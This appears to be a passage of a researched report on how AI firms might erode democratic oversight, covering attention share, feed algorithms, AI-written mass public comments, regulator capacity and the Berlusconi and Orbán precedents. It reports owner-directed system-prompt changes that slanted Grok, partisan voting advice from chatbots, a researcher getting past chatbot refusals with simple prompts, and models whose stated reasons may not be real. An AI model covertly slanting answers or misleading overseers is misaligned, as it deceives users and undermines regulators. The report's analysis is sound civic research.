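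These are upper limits, and real voters are much harder to move. Prat calculated from 2012 American survey data that Murdoch's News Corp could have overturned a 22-point lead if voters were this easily led. Prat then assumed that broadcasters could persuade no more people than Fox News had in 2000. That made 91% of voters immune, and News Corp's chance of swinging a presidential election was 9%. If 91% of the assistant's users were immune too, it could overturn a lead of less than 4 points.

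Attention share has already affected a merger. 21st Century Fox, which Murdoch owned, tried to buy the broadcaster Sky in 2017. The European Commission cleared the deal on competition grounds, since the companies mostly operated at different levels of the market. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Measuring and Protecting Media Plurality in the Digital Age*, the British competition regulator then calculated that Sky and Murdoch's newspapers would together have about 10% of the attention people in Britain gave to news. It recommended allowing the deal only if the buyer gave up Sky News, and the merger never went through. A regulator could apply the same test to an AI developer that wanted to buy a newspaper, even if ordinary competition law didn't treat chatbots and newspapers as rivals.

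By this measure, chatbots are still a small source of political news in the United States. Only 8% of Americans say they use them for information about elections, according to a Pew survey cited in *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів* (Сизов, 2026). Even if those people got half their election news from chatbots, their combined attention share would be about 4%. By contrast, at least one media organisation had a share of 8% or more in each of 36 countries that Prat and a co-author studied, according to Columbia Business School's *Who Controls Votes*.

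That comparison probably understates the control that AI companies have. People who read an AI summary at the top of their search results may not think they are using a chatbot. And if Halden's assistant summarises ten newspapers, its users may tell a survey that they follow ten sources, even though Halden has chosen what they see from all ten. The people most exposed may also have the fewest alternatives. In the 36-country data, older people, women, low earners and people without a degree used fewer news sources.

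### What feed algorithms change

About a quarter of American adults say social media is their main source of news, so the owner of a large platform may currently have more political influence than the maker of a chatbot. The best evidence comes from an experiment on X (formerly Twitter), which Elon Musk bought in 2022.

X let users choose between two feeds. One showed posts from accounts they followed, newest first. In the other, an algorithm selected and ordered posts, including some from accounts they didn't follow. In the summer of 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to one feed or the other for about seven weeks, then surveyed them (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026).

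| Change in percentage points | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Gave priority to issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Thought investigations of Donald Trump were unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Had a negative view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

Switching the algorithm on moved opinions on policy and current events by 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, while switching it off had no detectable effect. Neither change affected which party people supported or how hostile they were to the other side.

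Gauthier and colleagues think the difference arose because the algorithm showed people conservative activists, whom they then followed. People who had spent the seven weeks with the algorithm had 60% more posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds than people who hadn't. People still follow the accounts the algorithm recommended after they switch it off, which may explain why an earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram that only switched the algorithm off found no effect on political attitudes.

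Another possible explanation is that the participants who started on the chronological feed were unusual in ways the researchers couldn't measure. There were only about 1,200 of them, and they had deliberately chosen not to use the default. The study also didn't follow people after it ended, so it shows that people can keep following new accounts after their feed changes, but not how long their new opinions last.

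The effect was still more than three times as large as that of stealth persuasion in the trial by Velez and colleagues, though the comparison is rough because the two studies measured different opinions. A feed can also show a post about Halden's testing bill to millions of people who would never have asked about it.

The experiment doesn't show that Musk ordered the slant. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) describes a much larger study, by Twitter staff and academics, which put about 2 million users on a chronological feed. It found that the algorithm already favoured right-leaning politicians and news sources before Musk bought the company. An algorithm that promotes whatever gets the most reactions could produce a political slant by accident, and posts in X's algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes as those in the chronological one.

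### How AI makes feeds easier to control

The owner of a social media platform who wanted to change public opinion used to have to judge what posts said by rough signals, such as their author or number of shares. A language model can now read every post and score its argument. Two experiments used this method to reduce hostility between political parties, but they also show how an owner could use it for other purposes.

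Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, built a browser extension that reordered people's X feeds as they loaded. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices. The extension moved these posts down for some of the 1,256 participants and added more of them for others. After a week, people who saw fewer of these posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100, and people who saw more, only about 11 extra a day, felt 2.5 degrees colder.

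About three quarters of participants said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X. They also liked and shared posts about as often as before. An owner could therefore make a similar change without most users realising, and probably without losing much money.

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a longer test on Facebook, Reddit and X during and after the 2024 election. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to their normal feeds or to one of five alternatives, which made changes such as promoting posts that both parties would find valuable or adding news from reliable sources. Over six months, the alternatives reduced hostility between parties by about 0.03 standard deviations, which is very small, and did not improve people's knowledge of the news. However, the experiment changed feeds only on desktop computers, so participants who also used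 their phones still saw the normal feed there.

Neither experiment tried to change views on a policy, and opinions of an AI bill may not respond the way feelings about a party do. *How social media creators shape mass politics*, a field experiment from 2025, suggests that policy views are easier to change than feelings about a party. Researchers paid young American adults to follow progressive video creators during the 2024 campaign and tested them on what the creators posted. The participants' policy views moved to the left.

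### Changes to Grok

The owner of a chatbot can change its answers much faster than Murdoch could build a television channel. Musk controls xAI, whose chatbot Grok is built into X. Every conversation with Grok starts with a hidden set of instructions called a system prompt, and several changes to this prompt in 2025 reached users before anyone outside xAI knew about them.

In February 2025, X users discovered that new instructions had stopped Grok from naming Musk or Trump as prominent spreaders of misinformation. An xAI co-founder said an employee had made the change without approval (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). The company reversed the change.

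On 14 May, Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about other subjects. Users noticed within hours because the remarks were so out of place. xAI again blamed an unauthorised change, but did not say what had happened to the people responsible, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. IT-Online reported that xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts so that anyone could check them.

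xAI made the July change itself, rewriting Grok's instructions after Musk complained that the chatbot was "parroting legacy media". Users soon reported more conservative answers, which Lucas Hansen, a co-founder of the non-profit CivAI, attributed to the new prompt (Fortune, 2025). Grok also began praising Adolf Hitler in replies on X (PolitiFact). xAI then withdrew the changes (The Decoder, *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses*, 2025).

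The New York Times later measured how far Grok had moved by asking it 41 political questions under successive versions of its system prompt, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. By 11 July more than half the answers had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy. But FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) noted that about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues. The system prompt gave Musk only partial control over what the model had learned in training.

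Users and journalists caught these changes, and xAI reversed the worst of them out of embarrassment, without a regulator having to act. Public exposure therefore restrains owners, but it works best against crude changes. It would be much harder to notice an assistant that gave slightly less prominence to arguments for AI testing.

The February change is the most relevant to the feedback loop because it protected Grok's owner from criticism. None of the three incidents concerned AI regulation.

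### Rival chatbots with opposite slants

A study in October 2026 found that models from two companies had strong partisan slants in opposite directions. Convovo, a research and design studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in nearly 500 races in the American midterm elections. It told them to name one candidate and not to hedge. Grok chose the Republican in 92% of its answers and GPT chose the Democrat in 97%, according to Сизов. The two models agreed in fewer than 10% of the races.

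Grok's choices seem to have depended heavily on what it found online. Without web access, it refused to choose in 27 of 30 cases, according to Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d'Elon Musk* (2026). The researchers also found that some requests to Grok contained extra instructions they couldn't see, so publishing a system prompt may not reveal everything that affects an answer.

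Most people would not have received these recommendations. The researchers used the versions that companies sell to software developers, while the ordinary ChatGPT and Grok apps refused to answer. Parikh later got around the refusals with simple prompts, but few voters are likely to try. A slant could still affect answers to less direct questions, such as which issues matter most in an election.

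The disagreement between the two models is partly reassuring because no single company can bias every chatbot towards its preferred party. But the disagreement doesn't help people who use only one model, or correct a bias that both companies share.

Chatbots also make errors, which are a separate problem from slant. In 2025 the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists check about 3,000 answers to questions about the news from four leading AI assistants. The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers and major inaccuracies in 20%. Developers have since replaced those models, so the figures are out of date. Such errors can leave voters worse informed without helping anyone in particular, which would weaken democratic capacity but not necessarily protect AI developers.

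### Fewer readers for the press

AI companies may weaken the press without owning any of it, because people who read an AI's answer have less reason to visit the newspaper that did the reporting. The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 and found that they clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of the Google searches that produced an AI summary and 15% of those that didn't. They clicked on a source inside the summary in only 1% of the searches that produced one.

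The AI summaries probably didn't cause all of that gap, because Google shows them more often for some kinds of question than others. The figures also cover every kind of website, so they don't measure how much news publishers lost. If search supplied 40% of a newspaper's visits and AI summaries halved those visits, the newspaper would lose a fifth of its audience. That loss might lead it to close its technology desk, and in Besley and Prat's model it would also make the newspaper cheaper for the government to silence.

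Feed algorithms can have a similar effect. Gauthier and colleagues found that posts from news organisations appeared 58% less often in X's algorithmic feed than in its chronological one, while posts from political activists appeared 27% more often.

Some publishers now sell their articles to AI developers, which replaces part of their lost income but gives them a reason to avoid offending the buyer. In 2024 News Corp signed a five-year agreement with OpenAI that could be worth more than $250 million, according to the Wall Street Journal, which News Corp owns. That is about $50 million a year, or half a percent of News Corp's revenue, so News Corp could afford to lose it. A struggling local paper that got a tenth of its income this way would find the loss harder to absorb.

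### Technology owners and coverage of AI

Several people with large interests in AI also own news outlets or social media platforms:

- Musk's xAI bought X in 2025, which put a leading chatbot and a major platform under one owner.
- The Ellison family, whose fortune comes from the software company Oracle, took control of Paramount and its CBS News division in 2025. Oracle, which supplies computing power to AI developers, took a 15% stake in TikTok's American business in January 2026.
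- Jeff Bezos has owned the Washington Post since 2013. Amazon, which Bezos founded, is a major investor in Anthropic.

In February 2025 Jeff Bezos announced that the Washington Post's opinion pages would defend "personal liberties and free markets" and leave opposing views to other publications. This is the clearest example of an owner openly changing a newspaper's position on economic policy. An editor could take the announcement as a reason to reject an article calling for strict AI rules. But it applied only to the opinion pages, and it doesn't show that the Post has rejected such articles or softened its reporting on Amazon or Anthropic.

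None of the studies described here measured whether a licensing deal or a change of owner altered coverage of AI companies or AI rules. Critical reporting has continued. The New York Times investigated Grok, and Fortune and the technology newsletter Platformer covered its failures in detail. The Times was also suing OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of its articles, although it had licensed its work to Amazon. Publishers' financial interests can therefore push coverage of AI in either direction.

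The fact that outlets still publish critical articles after a deal doesn't prove that the deal has no effect, because nobody can count the investigations that editors chose not to start. Researchers could use the Fox News study's method to compare how outlets covered the same AI bills before and after a deal, with outlets that have no deal as a control group. They would need to measure how many stories each outlet ran and how many reporters it assigned to AI, as well as the tone of its coverage.

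## Case reports from regulators, legislatures and public consultations

Even well-informed citizens need a way to reach the officials and legislators who write rules. Mass letter campaigns have already flooded some of the channels citizens use, sometimes with letters in the names of people who knew nothing about them. But nobody has shown that AI-written letters changed a decision, and the recent changes at the bodies that oversee AI mostly have ordinary political causes.

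### How a rule gets made

Legislatures often set broad aims and leave the details to a regulator. In the United States, a federal agency then usually follows four steps:

1. It publishes a proposed rule.
2. Anyone can send a written comment.
3. It considers the comments and publishes a final rule, with its reasons and its answers to the significant points.
4. Anyone the rule harms can challenge it in court, where a judge can strike it down if the agency ignored something important.

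Suppose Halden's country uses this procedure to settle the details of its testing rule, and a campaign uses a chatbot to send a million different comments. Ten officials, each reading 100 a day, would need 1,000 working days, or about four years, to read them all. If the agency skips some comments or uses software to sort them, it may miss a point that a judge later considers significant, and Halden can sue over the omission.

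The content of public comments can matter a lot, but their number alone shouldn't decide anything, because comments aren't votes. In *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) collected 42.3 million comments sent to 44 US agencies since 2016 and used language models to trace what happened to them. When they could match a comment to a provision in the final rule, the provision used the comment's wording 26% of the time if the agency had added the provision and 11% of the time if it had modified it. These percentages exclude unmatched comments, and similar wording doesn't prove that the comment caused the change.

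Mass campaigns seem to achieve much less. According to research reviewed in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), these campaigns have little measurable influence on final rules, while former regulators say they value data and technical recommendations. A million versions of "this rule costs too much" may therefore waste an agency's time without changing its decision. Thousands of plausible technical objections would be a bigger problem, because the agency might have to answer each one.

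Language models don't yet seem to write that kind of comment well by default. When Spangher and colleagues asked models how to improve proposed rules, only 18% to 30% of the feedback matched points that human commenters had made. The models' comments were broad, with fewer citations and less first-hand experience than the human ones. A campaign might get better comments by giving a model real studies and complaints.

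### Fake comments before generative AI

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites or charging companies for faster service. The proposal received more than 22 million comments. The New York Attorney General later found that nearly 18 million of them were fake (Arbel 2021, *New York Attorney General*).

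| Source of the fake comments | Number | Position on net neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign funded by the broadband industry | more than 8.5 million | against |
| A 19-year-old in California | more than 7.7 million | for |
| Unidentified | more than 1.6 million | for |

The industry campaign cost $4.2 million, or a little under 50 cents per message, including half a million fake letters to Congress. The marketing companies it hired already had people's names and addresses, and claimed that these people had agreed to take part. One company used details stolen in a data breach. The Attorney General found no evidence that the broadband companies knew about the fraud, but three of the marketing companies agreed to pay $4.4 million.

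According to internal documents, the campaign wanted to give the FCC's chairman, Ajit Pai, "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal. Pai had voted against the rules two years earlier, so the comments were more useful for justifying the repeal than for persuading him. The FCC could have learned almost nothing about public opinion by counting them.

Faking public support was therefore cheap even before generative AI. Farrell and Schneier argued in *Grassroots' Bot Campaigns are Coming* (2021) that the investigators had caught this campaign because it was relatively crude, and that AI would make fake comments look genuine. If so, AI's main effect is to make fake campaigns harder to detect, because software can easily group a million copies of one letter but can't so easily link letters that are all different.

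### The Southern California air quality rules

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In June 2025 its board voted on rules that would have put a fee on new gas furnaces and water heaters and set rising sales targets for electric ones. The district received more than 20,000 comments against the rules, while most items on its agenda get fewer than ten.

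Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, organised the campaign through CiviClick, which calls itself an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Klink is a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas, which opposed the rules. He did not answer questions about who had paid, according to the Los Angeles Times investigation carried in GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*.

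That headline overstates the evidence. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that CiviClick offers its clients AI tools for personalising messages, but that its chief executive has denied using them in this campaign. Nobody outside the company has established whether the denial is true.

The number of fake letters is also unclear. The district contacted 172 people whose names appeared on the letters, and five replied. Two had sent their letters, and three knew nothing about them. Even if those five were typical, a sample that small is consistent with anything from about 15% to 95% of the letters being unauthorised. CiviClick says it contacted more than half a million people. If so, about 4% of them would have had to agree to send a letter for all the letters to be genuine.

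The board rejected the rules by seven votes to five, so two members could have reversed the result by changing their votes. People inside the agency told the Los Angeles Times that the emails had almost certainly influenced the decision. Klink said in a sponsored article that they had made "a massive difference", but as a consultant he has an obvious reason to exaggerate.

The board had plenty of other reasons to vote no:

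- Klink's wider campaign had won the support of almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups.
- A federal prosecutor had warned the board that his office would challenge any ban or penalty on gas appliances in court.
- Board members were worried about the cost to property owners and the strain on the electricity grid, according to Floodlight's *California board hits pause on plan to phase out gas appliances*.

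Floodlight's *The gas lobby is weakening Southern California's boldest clean-air plan in decades* describes how the gas industry and its allies had also got the rules weakened and delayed before the vote. The comments might have changed two votes or none. Finding out would require evidence from the undecided members themselves, such as messages in which they cited the emails as a reason for their vote.

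*Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026) describes a similar but much smaller campaign in the San Francisco Bay Area. A software company that uses AI sent at least 85 letters against a rule on gas water heaters. A business group, the Bay Area Council, had paid the company. Regulators noticed the opposition, and their staff recommended delaying the rule by a year. A few dozen letters that seem to come from worried neighbours may be more useful to a campaign than 20,000 that arouse suspicion, but here too nobody has shown that the letters caused the delay.

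### A data centre in New Mexico

None of those campaigns concerned AI. The closest case to AI regulation is Project Jupiter, a data centre that Oracle and OpenAI plan to use in southern New Mexico. Its developers need an air quality permit for the gas-powered system that would supply its electricity.

In the summer of 2026, residents complained that comments supporting the Project Jupiter data centre in New Mexico carried their names without permission. Some said this had happened after they spoke to canvassers for the data centre. The state's environment department ordered a public hearing (Bowling, 2026, *New Mexico Environment Department to hold hearing for Project Jupiter data center*). In August it changed its comment portal (KSFR, 2026, *New Mexico environment department updates public comment portal following fraud reports*).

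The state's Attorney General, Raúl Torrez, then analysed all 17,419 comments. Bowling (2026), in *New Mexico AG finds 'substantial share' of Project Jupiter public comments*, reported what Torrez found:

- Between 10,000 and 10,600 comments contained the same letter in favour of the project. They came from about 9,000 internet addresses.
- About 4,700 comments, most of them against the permit, came from just 17 internet addresses.
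- One computer sent 22 comments in the names of public officials, local governments and organisations. Several of the officials said they hadn't written or approved them.

That leaves fewer than 3,000 comments outside the two large groups. Neither pattern proves fraud, since a campaign group can pass on thousands of genuine letters from one office. Torrez said the analysis did not establish who was responsible for any comment, and he did not say that AI had written them. He asked the department to set the suspect comments aside until someone could verify them.

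The permit controls air pollution, not what OpenAI's models can do, so this case tests the third link only indirectly. It shows that AI infrastructure can attract the same tactics as gas heaters. Reporters exposed the problem and an elected official investigated it, so other institutions did their job. By early November the state and the developers had both asked to delay the hearing (Gentin, 2026, *State, developers ask to delay public hearing on Project Jupiter air*), while the finished buildings stood without power.

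### Letters to legislators

Legislators also use letters to judge what voters want. In 2020 the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested whether AI could imitate those letters by sending about 35,000 emails on six issues to roughly 7,200 American state legislators. People wrote some of the emails, and GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, wrote the rest. Kreps and Kriner compared how often legislators replied to each kind.

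On three issues, legislators replied about equally often to emails written by GPT-3 and emails written by people. On the other three, they replied to GPT-3's emails about two percentage points less often. Legislators and their staff were therefore nearly as willing to spend time on GPT-3's emails as on people's, even though GPT-3 was far weaker than current models.

The experiment did not measure whether anyone changed position, and an assistant may answer every letter without showing any of them to the legislator. Replying can also expose fake letters. Takemura describes how two county commissioners in North Carolina answered emails supporting a gas pipeline and learned that the supposed senders knew nothing about them. This check works when a campaign uses real people's names without their knowledge, but it would fail if the campaign invented a constituent and had a chatbot answer the reply.

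Legislators who expect fake letters might start to ignore all letters. In Halden's country, that would hurt a nurse who wrote to support the testing bill much more than it would hurt Halden, which can ask for a meeting.

### Congested offices and slow corrections

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe two ways that easily produced text could damage institutions without anyone breaking a rule. One is "congested bureaucracy", in which officials receive too many submissions. Writing a comment, appeal or records request used to take enough time and effort to keep the total within what officials could handle. With AI, each person or group does best by sending more, which slows the process for everyone.

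A long, careful letter used to suggest that someone cared enough to write it. Once anyone can use AI to produce one in seconds, officials not only have more letters to read but also lose that clue, even if every sender is real and agrees with every word.

In an "epistemic flood", false or doubtful claims spread faster than anyone can check them. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues give the example of robocalls that imitated President Biden's voice before New Hampshire's 2024 primary. The calls reached about 25,000 voters and led to an investigation across several states. A regulator faces the same imbalance when a comment cites a nonexistent study, which takes seconds to invent but may take an hour to rule out.

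There is some evidence that congestion has begun. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) found 84 cases in 11 countries in which a government service received a surge in the number or complexity of requests and an official or another reputable source blamed AI. These included public consultations on Japan's energy plan and on local planning in Britain. Some German social courts, which hear disputes about benefits, largely blamed AI for a 55% rise in cases in 2025.

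Schmitz and colleagues say they can't tell from their data how much of any surge AI caused. Only some of the surges began around the release of ChatGPT, and an agency with a backlog may find it convenient to blame AI. Some of the extra requests come from people who were always entitled to help but couldn't manage the forms, and AI has made government work better for them.

Based on past experience, Schmitz and colleagues think governments can probably stop most floods of requests. They can increase capacity by hiring staff, redesigning forms or using AI themselves, or they can discourage requests with fees, limits and in-person visits. Discouraging requests is much faster, but it makes services harder to use. Australia's government has considered bringing back fees for freedom of information requests, citing a wave of AI-generated requests. Reporters use such requests to investigate governments,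 including their dealings with AI companies, so discouraging them could weaken scrutiny and do more damage than the flood itself.

### The claim that AI destroys institutions

In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, Hartzog and Silbey make the much stronger claim that the way AI works degrades civic institutions such as courts, universities and the press, even when no one misuses it. They call current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions". In their view, AI erodes expertise, cuts short decision-making and isolates people from one another.

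The loss of expertise is the most worrying part for regulators. If the agency in Halden's country gave all its comment-reading to an assistant, experienced officials could tell for a few years when a summary looked wrong. Then they would retire, and their successors would never have read a thousand comments on model testing themselves. The agency might produce more rules than ever and still be unable to notice when the assistant was misleading it.

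Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), by contrast, argue in *Position* that AI can strengthen democracy by helping far more people deliberate, provided that it supports human judgment and doesn't replace it. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues are not optimistic overall, but they also accept that AI might make new kinds of institution possible by making thinking and coordination easier.

The disagreement is partly about whether agencies that adopt AI will lose expertise however carefully they do so. If the loss depends on how they use AI, agencies that require officials to read a random sample of comments themselves should keep their skills. Researchers could test this by planting errors in the AI's summaries and comparing how many officials catch at agencies with and without this requirement. Without such results, Hartzog and Silbey have identified a serious risk but haven't shown that it is inevitable.

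### Whether the overseers can oversee

Besides readable public comments, a regulator that wants to hold AI developers to a rule needs enough staff, technical expertise, access to the models, and the freedom to reach conclusions that its government or the industry won't like.

The main government bodies that test AI have different weaknesses. Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023 with £100 million and hired researchers from leading AI companies, so it has strong expertise. But ministers gave it no legal power to demand access to models. In February 2025 they renamed it the AI Security Institute and put more emphasis on crime and national security. The United States created a similar institute, which also relied on voluntary agreements with developers. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave it new duties, including supporting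 American industry and opposing burdensome regulation by foreign governments.

The EU's AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, has stronger powers to draw on. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate those models, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Commission also wants to build up Europe's AI industry, so the office is not independent in the way a central bank is.

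In the United States, independent commissions have also become easier for a president to control. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive customers, including AI developers. Congress had allowed presidents to remove its members only for reasons such as neglect of duty, but President Trump removed its two Democratic members in March 2025 without giving such a reason. In September the Supreme Court let him keep one of them, Rebecca Slaughter, out of office while it considered her case, and it had made similar orders about other agencies earlier that year. In 2024 the Court had also told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of ambiguous laws, which makes it riskier for an agency to apply an old law to a new technology.

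AI caused none of these changes. American conservatives had argued for more presidential control of agencies, and for less deference to agencies by judges, for decades before ChatGPT. They also argue that presidential control is more democratic because voters elect the president and not the commissioners. A president who wanted strict AI rules could use the same control to get them.

Losses like these add to background erosion rather than to the loop gain. They can still bring a country closer to a threshold, but counting them as damage done by AI would mean overestimating how strongly the loop reinforces itself.

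New Mexico Attorney General Raúl Torrez has argued in court that state agencies cut corners on legally required procedures for Project Jupiter, including by approving one application in two days, according to The CANDLE's *Attorney General Raúl Torrez Files Responses Backing Emergency Petitions* (2026). If he is right, an AI company's infrastructure benefited from weak oversight. But states were rushing approvals for large employers long before data centres existed, so the case would not show that AI caused the weak oversight.

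AI could reduce a regulator's capacity more directly, without the industry influencing anyone, in at least two ways. AI companies can pay the few people who understand advanced models far more than a government can. And as Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues point out, a regulator that suspects wrongdoing has to reconstruct how a company made its decisions. That is difficult if a model made the decisions, because the model's stated reasons may not be its real ones and trade secrets protect the other evidence.

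A regulator that lacks its own experts may also depend on the industry for information. Tran and colleagues looked for this in 2,664 substantial comments on 40 US government proposals and requests for information about AI. They found little sign that companies use comments to overwhelm officials with technical material. In comments of the same length, businesses cited less evidence than other groups, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law.

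That is only mildly reassuring, because the researchers counted sources and did not measure which ones officials believed. They also looked only at the public record, but companies can make their case in private meetings or through lobbyists. About half the research that commenters cited had not been peer reviewed, so officials still needed enough expertise to judge it themselves.

### AI that adds capacity

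Agencies flooded with AI-generated comments can also use AI to help read them. At least seven US federal agencies report using AI to analyse comments. In 2025 the British government tried an AI tool called Consult on more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures, and reported that the tool found nearly the same themes as officials did.

Outsiders can use such tools too. Spangher and colleagues' system recovered 88% of the links that an earlier researcher had found between net neutrality comments and the FCC's responses, and found many more that the FCC had not cited explicitly. A newspaper in Halden's country could use a similar system to check whether the regulator had answered only Halden's objections.

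However, AI that reads public comments can be biased. When Spangher and colleagues asked models to comment on proposed rules, most of the models agreed most often with government and industry and least often with labour unions. The study tested comments written by models, not summaries, but an agency should check for the same pattern before it trusts an AI summary. Former federal officials have also warned that courts may overturn rules made with AI, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026). An agency that saved six months by using AI could lose several years if a judge made it start again.

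AI can also draft laws. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, in Brazil, unanimously passed an ordinance about stolen water meters, and the councillor who proposed it then revealed that ChatGPT had written it. This shows that AI can save a small legislature work, and that councillors may not ask where a text came from. Their failure to ask would matter more if the text were an AI testing rule drafted by Halden's assistant.

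The most ambitious projects use AI to help people reach agreement. Citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people study an issue and make recommendations, usually have only 50 to 200 members, partly because they need trained staff to run the discussion. Enríquez and colleagues argue that AI could do much of the staff's work for thousands of people at once.

Researchers at Google DeepMind tested part of this idea in 2024 with an AI system called the Habermas Machine. Small groups of British adults wrote their opinions on a political question. The system drafted several group statements, predicted how each member would rank them, and picked the one likely to have the broadest support. It then revised that statement in response to members' criticisms. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and opinions within the groups moved closer together.

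People can still agree on a bad decision. The system did not check whether people's statements were true, and no government had promised to act on the results. A developer that supplied the mediator for a debate on AI rules could also influence the wording everyone ended up supporting.

Taiwan has come closer to turning deliberation into law. In 2024 its digital ministry sent text messages to 200,000 randomly chosen phone numbers about fraudulent online advertisements, many of which used fake images of celebrities. About 450 people, chosen to reflect the population, discussed the problem in small online groups, and AI helped summarise the discussions. The participants supported making platforms verify advertisers and share liability for losses from scams. The legislature passed a law with similar requirements the same year.

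The process was also hard to flood because nobody could join by sending a letter. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues recommend random selection partly for this reason, though organisers still have to confirm that each participant is a real person.

Taiwan's law imposed costs on some of the world's largest technology companies, which the feedback loop is supposed to prevent. But online scams have few defenders. The government already wanted to act, and the assembly probably made the law easier to pass. A harder test would be a rule that citizens recommended but both their government and its AI suppliers opposed.

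## How democracies have weakened and recovered

Experiments and police records mostly test one link of the loop at a time. The history of countries whose democracies have weakened covers longer sequences of events, including what happened to the companies the government favoured and whether voters could undo the damage. In Italy, Hungary and Poland, voters eventually removed the government. Reversing its help to favoured companies took longer, and in Italy little of that help was reversed. In Georgia, voters had neither removed the government nor reversed its help to favoured companies by the end of 2025.

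### Italy

Italy weakened its broadcasting rules, to Silvio Berlusconi's benefit, a decade before he entered politics. The Constitutional Court allowed private television in 1976, but only local stations. Berlusconi got around this by having stations all over the country play the same tapes at the same time. In October 1984 judges in three cities ordered the broadcasts to stop. Within days, Prime Minister Bettino Craxi, a friend of Berlusconi's, issued a decree that put them back on the air. In 1990 parliament passed a law that let Berlusconi keep three national channels, and five ministers resigned in protest.

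Berlusconi's television channels later won him votes. *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV* (Durante, Pinotti and Tesei, 2019) compared towns that could receive his network, Mediaset, in the early 1980s with towns that got it a few years later. When his new party first stood for election in 1994, its vote share was about one percentage point higher in the towns with early access. The effect lasted for five elections.

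Mediaset showed almost no news in those early years, so political argument can't explain the whole effect. The effect was strongest among heavy viewers, mostly older people and those who had been children at the time. People who had watched as children did worse on literacy and numeracy tests as adults and were less involved in civic life, which the researchers think made them more receptive to Berlusconi's simple language. Older viewers seem to have formed a habit of watching and stayed when Mediaset added news programmes that favoured its owner. Velez and colleagues' trial of stealth persuasion lasted eight weeks, which was too short to detect an influence this slow.

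Once in office, Berlusconi's government protected the channels. The Constitutional Court had ruled in 1994 that three were too many for one owner, and in 2002 it gave one of them, Rete 4, until the end of 2003 to move to satellite. Parliament passed a law that would have saved Rete 4, but the president refused to sign it. The government then issued a decree that kept the channel on the air. In 2004 parliament passed a revised law that capped each owner at 20% of the revenue of a market that included television, newspapers, books, films and advertising. This market was so large that Mediaset could still grow. Meanwhile Europa 7, which had won a national television licence in 1999, could not broadcast because the state had given it no frequencies.

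Mediaset also profited from Berlusconi's political power. *Market-Based Lobbying* (DellaVigna, Durante and colleagues, 2016) found that companies moved their advertising towards Mediaset when he was prime minister, especially companies in heavily regulated industries, which had the most to gain from a friendly government. It estimated that this raised Mediaset's profits by about €1 billion between 1994 and 2009.

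Voters could still remove Berlusconi. His coalition lost in 1996 and again in 2006, when it lost the lower house by about 25,000 votes out of 38 million. He left office for the last time in 2011, during a debt crisis, after losing his majority in parliament. But the centre-left governments elected in 1996 and 2006 never required him to give up either politics or his television channels.

Italy comes closest of the four countries to a full loop. Lenient rules let Berlusconi build a television network, which brought him votes and so helped him win office. Holding office then brought him more lenient rules and more advertising. But the loop gain seems to have been well below 1, since an advantage of about one percentage point in some towns did not stop him from losing two elections.

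An Italian referendum in June 1995 shows how hard it can be to tell whether regulation has been disabled. Italians voted on whether to limit each owner to one national television channel. Berlusconi's channels campaigned against the limit, and about 57% of voters rejected it. Most voters got the outcome they voted for, but the result doesn't show how many of them simply liked the channels and how many were persuaded by the campaign.

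### Hungary

Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won two thirds of the seats in Hungary's parliament in 2010 and used them first to write a new constitution. According to Global Rift's *Can Hungary Undo Orbánism Without Copying It?* (2026), it also filled the Constitutional Court, the prosecution service and the media regulator with loyalists, many on terms of nine or twelve years. Parliament could change many of the new laws only by another two-thirds vote, so a later government with an ordinary majority would have had to keep them.

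Orbán's allies then took over much of the press. In late 2018 several pro-government businessmen gave their newspapers, websites and television stations to a new foundation called KESMA. Reuters reported that it had more than 400 outlets (Szakacs and Dunai, 2018).

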